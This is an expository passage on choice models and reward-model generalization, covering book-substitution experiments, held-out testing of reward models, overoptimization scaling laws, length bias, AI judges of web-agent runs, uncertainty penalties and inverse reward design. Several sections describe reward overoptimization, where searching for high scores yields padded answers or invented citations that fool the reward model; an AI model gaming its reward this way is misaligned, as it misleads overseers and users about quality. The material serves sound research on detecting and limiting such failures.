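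### An experiment with ten books

Comparing the two approaches on real choices requires knowing which options people substitute for each other. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) measured this in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*. They showed 9,265 people ten books from Amazon's bestseller lists, in random order and at random prices between $3 and $7. Participants saw each book's cover, plot description, author, genre, year, number of pages and five reviews. After participants chose a book, the researchers removed it and asked them to choose again from the other nine. The choices were hypothetical, but participants responded to the prices and chose in line with the genres they said they liked.

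The researchers fitted several models to the first choices only and used them to predict the second choices. Plain logit has to predict that readers who lose their favourite book will move to the other books in proportion to those books' popularity. A mixed logit model could also use the listed attributes, and others used embeddings of the covers or texts, compressed to a few numbers per book. The table shows how much each source reduced the prediction error compared with plain logit.

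| What the model used | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Listed attributes | 11.7% |
| Plot descriptions | 17% |
| Reviews | 23% |

The review model needed only two numbers per book. One separated fiction from non-fiction, and the other distinguished between kinds of fiction. Adding the listed attributes did not improve the model further, probably because reviewers already mention what matters about a book's genre and style.

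The review model is also an attribute model, so its success came from describing the books better, not from replacing attributes with similarity. It gives each reader random weights on numbers that describe the books, but takes those numbers from reviews instead of a catalogue. In an earlier version of the paper, Compiani and colleagues used similarity more literally, in a model where the correlation between two books depended directly on the distance between them. That model predicted worse than mixed logit, whether they measured distance in embeddings or in listed attributes.

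The average improvement hides some large errors. Each row below gives the share of readers who switched from one book to its most popular replacement and the share that each model predicted.

| Book removed | Most popular replacement | Actual | Plain logit | Attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* (self-help) | *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
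| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | *The Inmate* (mystery) | 32.5% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King* (fantasy) | *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* (fantasy) | 27.5% | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |

The two fantasy books belong to the same series, but all three models predicted that readers of the first would most often turn to *Please Tell Me*, a mystery. Compiani and colleagues suspect that the first choices contained too little information about some books. Every prediction in the table is also too low, and most are closer to the plain logit figure than to the true one.

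### Why poor embeddings lead back to plain logit

Christensen and Compiani (2026) explain this drift in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*. A mixed logit model makes two books close substitutes only if readers' weights on their shared features vary. If an embedding describes the books badly, large variances do not help the model fit the choices, so the estimated variances shrink towards zero. The embedding then has no influence on substitution, and the model reduces to plain logit, with the IIA property that the analyst may have chosen mixed logit to avoid. In a simulation with 10 products and 10,000 consumers, as Christensen and Compiani added more noise to the product descriptions, the predictions moved steadily from the true substitution rate to plain logit's.

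Their remedy adjusts the prediction after the model has been fitted:

corrected prediction = average over people of [model's prediction + weights × (actual choice − predicted probabilities)]

The weights depend on how a change in the model's parameters would affect both the predicted choices and the quantity of interest. Suppose that whenever *Ashes & Star* was expensive, more people chose *Serpent & Wings* than the model predicted. Those readers probably see the two books as closer substitutes than the model implies, so the correction raises the predicted rate of switching. The correction uses only first choices, and the analyst need not know what is wrong with the embedding.

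The uncorrected review model identified the closest substitute for four of the ten books and the corrected model for seven, compared with about one for random guessing. For the three additional books, which include *Ashes & Star*, the uncorrected model had picked *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book in the experiment. Three books are limited evidence for the correction, although the simulations also support it. The correction also assumes that the fitted model is not too far from the truth. In the simulation, the correction's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96% of the time with perfect descriptions but only 82% with the noisiest ones.

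### Removing a known option is easier than adding an unknown one

Both tests remove a familiar book, but a forecaster usually wants to know what happens when an unfamiliar one is added. The models had a constant for every book, which can't be estimated for an unpublished book because it has no record. In these models the embedding affects only substitution, so it can't predict how popular the new book will be. The correction is similarly limited because it needs recorded choices that involve the option.

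Reviews, the best source of information, are also unavailable before a book appears. Compiani and colleagues say that for a hypothetical product, analysts must build the embedding from marketing material or early listings. In their experiment, using plot descriptions gave about three-quarters of the improvement that using reviews did. They also advise against using the method when a change would lead firms to redesign their products. The embedding only correlates with what readers care about, and a redesign could change one without the other. For example, a publisher that copied the cover style of popular thrillers would move a book in the embedding without making its story more exciting.

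Singh, Liu and Yoganarasimhan (2024), in *Choice Models and Permutation Invariance*, tested the arrival of a new product, but only in simulation. They trained a neural network to predict each product's market share from its own features and the combined features of its competitors. The network can accept a new product because it describes products only by their features, without a separate constant for each. They trained it on 100 simulated markets with ten products each and then added an eleventh. When consumers followed a mixed logit model, the network's predicted shares were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for plain logit and 0.2 for a mixed logit model of the correct form. When consumers followed plain logit, the average error was 2.3 points for the network and 0.4 for plain logit.

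A flexible model was therefore better than a wrong formula but much worse than the right one. The simulation was also an easy test, because Singh and colleagues drew the new product's features from the same distribution as those of the old products, which made it more like a new book in a familiar genre than the first audiobook.

### A rule for each kind of newness

Similarity is the better starting point for a near-duplicate. The analyst gives the copy the original's utility and, to predict substitution, puts the two in one nest or correlates their utilities. Attribute weights and similarities give almost the same value here, so the remaining risk is that the description misses a difference, such as one wrong digit in a medical dose.

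Attributes are the better choice for a new combination of familiar values. For example, travellers may already know a 20-minute trip for $2, a 20-minute trip for $6 and a 40-minute trip for $2. With the earlier weights of 0.05 per minute and 0.4 per dollar, these have utilities of −1.8, −3.4 and −2.8. A new 40-minute trip for $6 is both slow and expensive, so it should be worse than all three, and adding up the weights gives −4.4. An average of the known trips can never fall below −3.4. If each differing attribute halves a trip's similarity to the new one, the similarity-weighted average is about −2.8, roughly the same as the slow, cheap trip. The analyst should still check whether the attributes really add up by testing the weights on combinations left out of the fitting. If they don't, a more flexible model is worth trying if there are enough records to train it.

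Outside the observed range, the weights can suggest the direction of an effect but not how far it continues. Calculating the forecast twice, once with the straight line and once with no further effect beyond the last observed value, shows how much this matters. Suppose no recorded fare exceeded $8 and a new 20-minute service costs $20. Against the ordinary bus at −2.8, the straight line gives the service 0.2% of travellers, and a line that goes flat at $8 gives it 20%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which line the planner assumes. When a program will search for the highest score, it is safer to use the lower value, so that harmful attributes go on reducing the score beyond the observed range while attractive ones stop adding to it. The 2,000-word answer would then score 5 instead of 20, no higher than a 500-word one.

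Neither method can value an attribute that never varied in the feedback. A driverless taxi matches an ordinary taxi on every recorded attribute, so a similarity model gives it the ordinary taxi's value. An attribute model with the usual penalty gives the missing driver a weight of zero and produces the same value. Their agreement is not evidence that the value is right, because neither model accounts for the missing driver. Using the bus's constant for people who would walk to BART led to a similar error. General knowledge, such as GIFT takes from a language model, may suggest whether passengers will mind having no driver, but measuring how much they mind requires choices between rides with and without one.

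## Testing a reward model on responses unlike its training data

A developer can check a reward model by leaving some of the feedback out of training and seeing how well the model predicts it. Most developers hold out a random sample, perhaps one comparison in ten. Those comparisons involve the same kinds of prompt, the same language models and the same labellers as the training data, so the test measures how well the reward model predicts preferences on similar data and reveals little about how well it judges other kinds of response.

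Suppose labellers preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs, because it usually contained more useful facts. One reward model scores responses only by word count. Another scores their content and matches the labellers' choices 75% of the time, whichever response is longer. On a random sample of these pairs, the word-count model is 80% accurate and the content model 75%. Then a new language model starts padding its answers, and labellers prefer the longer one in only 40% of pairs. The word-count model's accuracy falls to 40%, while the content model's stays at 75%. A larger random sample of the original pairs would not have helped predict this drop, because it would only have measured the word-count model's 80% more precisely.

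Random sampling can also put the same response in both the training and test sets. If A beat B and B beat C in the training data, predicting the preference between A and C requires hardly any extrapolation.

### What to hold out instead

A more informative test holds out everything of one kind. The table lists four ways to do this.

| What the developer holds out | What the test can reveal | What it can't reveal |
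|---|---|---|
| All responses from certain language models | Errors on unfamiliar ways of writing | Which feature of the writing caused them |
| All pairs with a certain attribute, such as those where the shorter response won | How much the score depends on that attribute | Dependence on attributes the developer didn't think of |
| All responses to certain tasks, such as coding | Whether the learned preferences carry over to new subjects | Errors on new kinds of response to old tasks |
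| A whole dataset | The combined effect of new prompts, responses and labellers | Which of these caused the errors |

None of these splits can test an attribute that never varied in the feedback.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, held out prompts and language models separately from training. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, judged by another reward model, ArmoRM, instead of people. They then measured how closely each model's ranking of responses matched ArmoRM's, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On new prompts, a standard reward model scored 0.705 when the familiar language models wrote the responses and 0.587 when four new ones did. If there are no ties, it agreed with ArmoRM on 85% of pairs in the first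 case and 79% in the second.

The four new language models were all fairly small, so their responses may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank, even for a reward model trained on their style. One way to separate novelty from difficulty is to train a second reward model on the held-out kind of response and measure how well it ranks responses of that kind.

### New responses did more harm than new prompts

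An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), translated prompts, summaries or both into French, Spanish and German to test a reward model that scored English summaries. It measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs of summaries and gets 80 right has a calibration error of zero.

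| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and translating the summaries lowered it by nearly seven. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed more, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text.

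Good calibration on near-nonsense has little practical value, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. The moderate changes matter more because the text is familiar enough to get a confident score but different enough to make that score unreliable. Results for the translated summaries resembled those for summaries with about 15% of their words scrambled. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambling resembles any real shift, and they point out that the original verdict may no longer hold for a badly scrambled summary.

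Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. In this task the prompt contains the text to summarize, so a reward model whose accuracy hardly drops when that text turns into nonsense can't be relying much on comparing the summary with its source.

### What a search for high scores finds

Searching for responses that a reward model scores highly can produce responses that nobody chose to include in a fixed test set. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the overoptimization that can result. This required far more labels than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally,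 they searched for responses that scored high on a smaller model and scored those responses with the gold model.

They measured how far a search had moved from the language model's ordinary responses by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n selection this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average gold score R, measured from its starting level, followed two curves:

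best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how quickly the search improves the responses at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and its training data, and both differ between the two methods. The table uses invented values for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the reward model's own score rises by 1 for each unit of d.

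| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and would return to its starting level at d = α/β, which in this example takes about 24 million responses. The reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would miss it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning covered a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

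Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training distribution. Their example is length bias, and they had seen language models produce overlong answers in related experiments. Their reason is that random errors in the score don't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still indicates a better response.

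More comparisons and larger reward models both led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold model and the smaller reward models had the same GPT-3 architecture, so they probably shared some mistakes, which would make the smaller models look more reliable than they are. The design also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

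Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Searching further helps only until K reaches about ln M, and each doubling of the data raises that limit by the same small amount. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak true reward closely followed a straight line in √ln M, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well.

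The theory behind the formula assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody has judged. The reward models in the experiment had to extrapolate because all the test prompts were new, yet their gains grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The test was fairly mild, since the same language model wrote the responses for training and testing.

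### Gains that didn't carry over to another dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) held out whole datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of weak-to-strong training. In this method, a small model learns from the original labels and then labels more data for a larger model, the student. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hope the student will outperform its teacher.

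Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset and tested it on that dataset's held-out pairs and on the other two datasets about the same quality. The table shows four cases in which a student beat its teacher on held-out pairs from its training dataset but gained little or nothing on the other datasets. The confidence method trains the student to make confident predictions instead of copying the teacher's errors. Anchoring keeps the student's embeddings close to their original values.

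| Student and method | Training dataset | Gain there, in points | Other dataset | Gain there, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | UltraFeedback | +1.7 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.6 |
| Llama, confidence | Anthropic Harmless | +3.3 | RAIL | −0.3 |
| Qwen, confidence | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.2 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.4 |
| Qwen, anchoring | HelpSteer3 | +0.3 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.6 |

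Many other combinations did transfer. The same Llama student that gained 0.6 points on Anthropic Helpful gained 5.8 on HelpSteer3. A developer who had tested only on UltraFeedback could not have predicted this difference.

Most of the student's shortfall on unfamiliar datasets came from the change of dataset rather than from its small teacher. Le and colleagues also trained large models directly on each dataset's original labels, which shows how hard each dataset is. On an unfamiliar dataset, the standard student scored an average of 6.4 points below a large model trained on that dataset. A large model trained on a different dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points below it, so better labels of the same kind would have closed only a small part of the gap.

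The gap behind that average differs greatly between the two qualities. From Le and colleagues' accuracy figures, it works out to 8.4 points among the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 points among the harmlessness ones. In a few cases, a model trained on a different dataset even did better than one trained on the dataset being tested. A Llama model trained on RAIL ranked 96.5% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF correctly, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

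The gap has more than one cause. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People judged the responses in both datasets, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Part of the gap may come from disagreement between labellers rather than errors of extrapolation, because no single score can agree with two groups that would give opposite verdicts on the same pair.

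### Why length and format carry so much weight

A reward model can lower its training loss by using any feature that correlates with approval, and length is among the easiest to detect. In the example where the longer response wins 80% of the time, scoring every longer response higher by ln 4, or 1.39, reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50, even if the model uses nothing but length. Checking the facts would reduce the loss further, but it is much harder to learn.

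Whether longer responses tend to be preferred depends on the dataset. Le and colleagues report that the longer response was preferred in 56–59% of pairs in the helpfulness datasets but in only 34–43% in the harmlessness datasets, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest answer. A reward model that learned from the helpfulness datasets that longer is better would apply the wrong rule to the harmlessness datasets.

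Model capacity also seems to matter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features involved.

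Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, trace the problem to scores that depend on the response and largely ignore the prompt. They split the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which would remain if the prompt were unknown, and a part that the prompt adds. Standard training rewards any increase in the total gap, so the gap can grow entirely because the model favors long or well-formatted responses in general. They prioritize training pairs with a small prompt-free gap, since a general tendency to favor one response can't explain which response was preferred in those pairs. This account also fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that random prompts did surprisingly little damage.

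### Familiar responses, unfamiliar preferences

If scores depend too little on the prompt, reward models should do badly when the prompt determines which response is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,097 such cases. For each one, language models answered the same question in four styles that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Other prompts then described situations in which exactly one of the four responses was suitable. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suited a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one suited a safety workshop for teenagers.

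Each response is the right choice for one prompt in four, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 25%. The best of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, picked the right response 49.27% of the time, about a third of the way from 25% to a perfect score. Qwen3-235B is a large general-purpose language model, and it ranked all four responses at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a far smaller conventional reward model, came within 0.2 percentage points of it.

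The two models differed much more in consistency. Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways and checked whether each model ranked the four responses the same way every time. The Skywork model did in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, the larger model, did in 16%, so its ranking usually changed with the wording.

RMGAP tests reward models on unfamiliar preferences rather than unfamiliar responses. Its responses are ordinary chatbot text from seven leading language models, and a reward model's training data might well contain similar text, but the request for a less popular style may be new. A reward model could therefore do well on RMGAP and still fail on a response unlike any it has seen, or the reverse. Language models also wrote all the prompts after seeing the responses, and real users may express their wishes less clearly.

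### Do the proposed repairs work on shifted data?

Most repairs try to keep training from distorting what the underlying language model has already learned. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part of the network that generates text and trains it to keep producing the preferred responses. This part shares its embedding with the reward score, so the embedding has to remain useful for generating text as well as predicting verdicts. Le and colleagues' anchoring method penalizes the squared distance between each embedding and its original value. The table gives the accuracy of standard training first, then that of the repaired version.

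| Repair | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation, 400,000 pairs | 72.1% → 73.2% | HHH-Alignment: 73.4% → 79.8%; MT-Bench: 71.2% → 73.4% |
| Text generation, 40,000 pairs | 68.8% → 71.5% | HHH-Alignment: 70.3% → 78.7%; MT-Bench: 69.1% → 73.0% |
| Anchoring, Llama trained on HelpSteer3 | 75.7% → 77.6% | Anthropic Helpful: 54.4% → 61.2%; UltraFeedback: 68.7% → 71.8% |
| Anchoring, Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 | 72.7% → 76.1% | Anthropic Helpful: 59.4% → 56.8%; UltraFeedback: 67.6% → 72.1% |

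With 40,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues' repair beat standard training with 400,000 on both unfamiliar tests, though it did slightly worse on familiar data. Testing only on a random split of the training data would therefore have hidden most of its benefit. Leaving the embedding unchanged gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests in the 400,000-pair experiment, so some adaptation is necessary.

Anchoring is less dependable. It lowered the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, close to the 5.2-point gap of an ordinary large model trained on the original labels. Anchoring therefore removed most of the harm done by the small teacher's labels but did little to reduce the difficulty of moving between datasets. The Qwen model still failed on Anthropic Helpful at every anchoring strength Le and colleagues tried. Anchoring did help in a small test of practical use, in which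 Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses. Their success rate rose from 45.2% to 48.9%.

Hong and colleagues tried centring the rewards by adding a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. They argue that standard training widens score gaps partly by lengthening the embedding vectors, which gives unfamiliar responses extreme scores. The table shows the results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect small errors and avoid favouring a response for its attractive style. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs.

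| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Centring raised the reward model's accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, with no overall improvement, as one would expect if the score came to depend less on style. This could still be useful, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence from the RM-Bench paper that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a language model performs after training with the reward model, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. In their own experiment, a language model trained with the centred rewards wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with standard rewards, and did slightly better in a comparison that corrects for length (9.0% wins against 8.4%). But *BaseReward*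 (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty and a correction for length and adopted neither.

A more direct approach is to train the reward model to ignore differences that should not matter. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on reworded inputs in one set of difficult chat examples, and it also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. But this method also has to generalize beyond its training data, and it did not bring the same benefit on safety questions, probably because the data contained no explicit examples of them.

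### Judging what software agents do

A software agent responds with a series of actions, such as opening pages, filling in forms and running commands, and their consequences may not appear in the text a judge reads. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests AI judges on recorded web-agent runs that experts had labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. The judges saw the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the text of the final page, but no screenshots.

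Each question is scored by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The judges scored 84–90% on needless repetition, but the general-purpose language models among them scored only 27–34% on side effects. Repetition is visible in the list of actions. A side effect might be a changed setting on a page that the agent left long before the end, and a judge has to know what the page looked like before and whether the user wanted the change to recognise it.

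Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions, never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it would have detected none at the usual threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would help only a little, because the model gave a run with side effects a higher probability than a run without them just 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 19 runs in the test had side effects, so the 62% estimate is imprecise.

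Kev-4B approved 88% of the successful runs, but 35% of the runs it approved had failed. The general-purpose models approved only 35–65% of the successful runs, but a smaller share of their approvals, 11–23%, were wrong. If a developer used Kev-4B's approvals as rewards, about a third of the rewards would go to failed runs.

Overall accuracy can hide such errors when success is rare. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) splits its data by task, so that no test task helps shape the judging criteria. In one of its two benchmarks, 10 of the 62 test runs succeeded. A judge that called every run a failure would be right 84% of the time, so the useful measure is how often a judge gives credit to a failed run.

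Long runs are harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has judges compare whole runs, in which an agent may recover from a mistake or drift away from a sensible plan. A judge has to follow the tool outputs through many steps to tell which happened.

To prevent a harmful action, a judge has to evaluate it before the agent carries it out. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a benchmark of 3,000 single decisions, for which the judge is given only the task, the available tools, the earlier steps and the proposed action. The benchmark can test whether a judge separates useful steps from pointless ones, but it probably contains few actions that did serious damage, because its decisions come from runs that succeeded or scored above 0.8.

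## Estimating uncertainty about a new option and marking it down

A test on held-out data measures how often a reward model misjudges a certain kind of response, but it can't identify which responses the model will misjudge later. For that, a developer needs an uncertainty estimate for each response as well as a score. A program searching for high scores can then mark down any response that the feedback contains little evidence about. Developers mostly estimate this kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, with an ensemble or a Bayesian linear head. An ensemble measures how much several reward models disagree, while a Bayesian linear head calculates how well the comparisons in the feedback determine one model's weights.

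### The spread of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that a developer trains for the same task with different random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. If K models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the usual estimates are

r = average of the K scores

u = √( [sum of (rₖ − r)² over the models] / (K − 1) )

Suppose five models score a familiar response 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The mean score r is 1.0 and the standard deviation u is 0.1. If they score a new response 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 2.2 and 2.7, then r is 1.5 and u is about 1.0.

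The models will disagree where evidence is missing only if the developer trains them in the right way. With the usual penalty on large weights, five models would all give a weight of zero to an attribute that never varied in the comparisons, so they would agree about it despite having no data on it. *RewardUQ* describes a version that instead penalizes each model for moving away from its own random starting weights. A weight that the comparisons don't affect then keeps a different value in each model, so the models disagree about any response that has the corresponding attribute.

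The models' scores also need a common level. Comparisons do not determine that level, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another, which would make u large even though both rank the answers identically. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models towards the same level. *RewardUQ* notes that developers often overlook this step.

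Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so many developers let the ensemble members share most of a network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass through the data instead of three. But if the shared embedding leaves out some information about an option, none of the heads can use it.

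### A Bayesian linear head

The second estimator uses a single model. It keeps the embedding z of each response fixed and fits only the final weights θ, so that r = θᵀz. Before seeing any data, the developer assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and precision λ, where precision is one divided by the variance. The comparisons then narrow the range of plausible weights. *RewardUQ* calculates the remaining uncertainty as

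H = λI + [sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the comparisons]

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. H adds up the evidence in each direction of the embedding, so its inverse gives lower uncertainty in directions with more evidence.

Suppose an embedding has two features, and in each of 100 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. With λ = 1, H is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. A response with embedding (1, 0) has u = 1/√101, or about 0.1, and a response with embedding (0, 1) has u = 1. Another 300 comparisons of the same kind would roughly halve the first value of u and leave the second unchanged.

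This version of H simplifies the full calculation, which multiplies each comparison's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the verdict. That factor is at most 0.25. If the model predicted a probability of 0.5 for every verdict, the 100 comparisons would contribute 25 to H instead of 100, and u along the first feature would be 0.20. If it predicted 0.9 for every verdict, the comparisons would contribute 9, and u would be 0.32. *RewardUQ* leaves the factor out because it depends on θ, so keeping it would mean recomputing the whole sum after each new batch of feedback. The simplified u does not depend on who won the comparisons, so it measures the amount of evidence but not whether labellers agreed. It also needs rescaling before anyone can read it as a range of plausible scores.

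### Subtracting the uncertainty

The simplest way to use u is a cautious score:

cautious score = r − βu

Here β sets the degree of caution, whereas in earlier sections it was the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the formula applied to the familiar and new responses from the ensemble example.

| β | Familiar response (r = 1.0, u = 0.1) | New response (r = 1.5, u = 1.0) | Higher score |
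|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | New |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | New |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Familiar |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.50 | Familiar |

The choice switches from the new response to the alternative when β rises above 0.56. *RewardUQ* computes its ranges of plausible scores, r ± βu, with β = 2 for an ensemble of small heads and β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Those settings would lead to different choices here, so a developer can't copy β from one method to another. The new response has the higher expected score whatever β is, so rejecting it to avoid a bad surprise gives up an expected gain of 0.5.

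When every candidate is novel in the same way, the penalty lowers all their scores by a similar amount and has little effect on their ranking. This is reasonable because the shared novelty cancels when candidates are compared. For example, two responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1. Both have the same value for the second feature, so the uncertainty about which is better depends only on the difference between their embeddings, (1, 0), and is only 0.1.

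### Two ways for the penalty to fail

Suppose the new response scores 1.5 because the fitted weight on the first feature is 1 and the response's embedding is (1.5, 1). Its uncertainty u is about 1.0, nearly all of it from the unfamiliar second feature. If the network had not learned to represent what is new about the response, the embedding could instead be (1.5, 0). The score would still be 1.5, but u would fall to 0.15. With β = 1, the cautious score would be 1.35, well above the familiar response's 0.90, so the penalty would not stop the new response from ranking higher. This could happen when a chatbot cites an invented article in the same wording as a genuine citation. Adding more heads would not help, because they would all receive the same embedding.

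The penalty can also fail when the embedding does reflect the novelty. In the earlier length example, labellers had judged answers of 100 to 500 words, and the fitted line gave a 2,000-word answer a value of 20 when readers would value it at 2.5. Suppose five models estimate the value of each hundred words at 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. Then r = 5 and u = 0.4 for a 500-word answer, and r = 20 and u = 1.6 for a 2,000-word answer. The spread has grown, as it should, but with β = 2 the cautious scores are 4.2 and 16.8. Because r and u both grow in proportion to length, the longer answer scores higher for every β below 12.6.

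The spread among the five models reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but all five assume that the line is straight. A Bayesian linear head makes the same assumption. A Gaussian process with a local kernel does not, and its uncertainty returns to the level it had before any data as a new answer's similarity to the known answers falls to zero.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this problem in which a person writes a robot's reward function by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, expecting it to encounter only grass and dirt paths. When the robot encounters lava, the reward function returns an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

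Their method treats the written function as evidence about what Alice wanted. It assumes that Alice chose a function that would make the robot behave well on the terrain Alice had in mind:

P(written function, given true weights w) ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the resulting behaviour on the expected terrain)

The constant b represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. Weights become unlikely if the robot's behaviour on grass and dirt would have been poor under them. The weight on lava did not affect that behaviour, so every value of it remains as plausible as before. The method keeps this whole range of possible weights.

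The robot then samples weights from this range and chooses the route with the best worst case. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one cell of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. The sampled weights on lava are −10, 0 and +10.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −16 | −6 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
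| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that plans for the average crosses the lava, just as it would if it knew the weight was zero, while one that plans for the worst case goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of such planning as keeping the variance of the reward low across the sampled weights.

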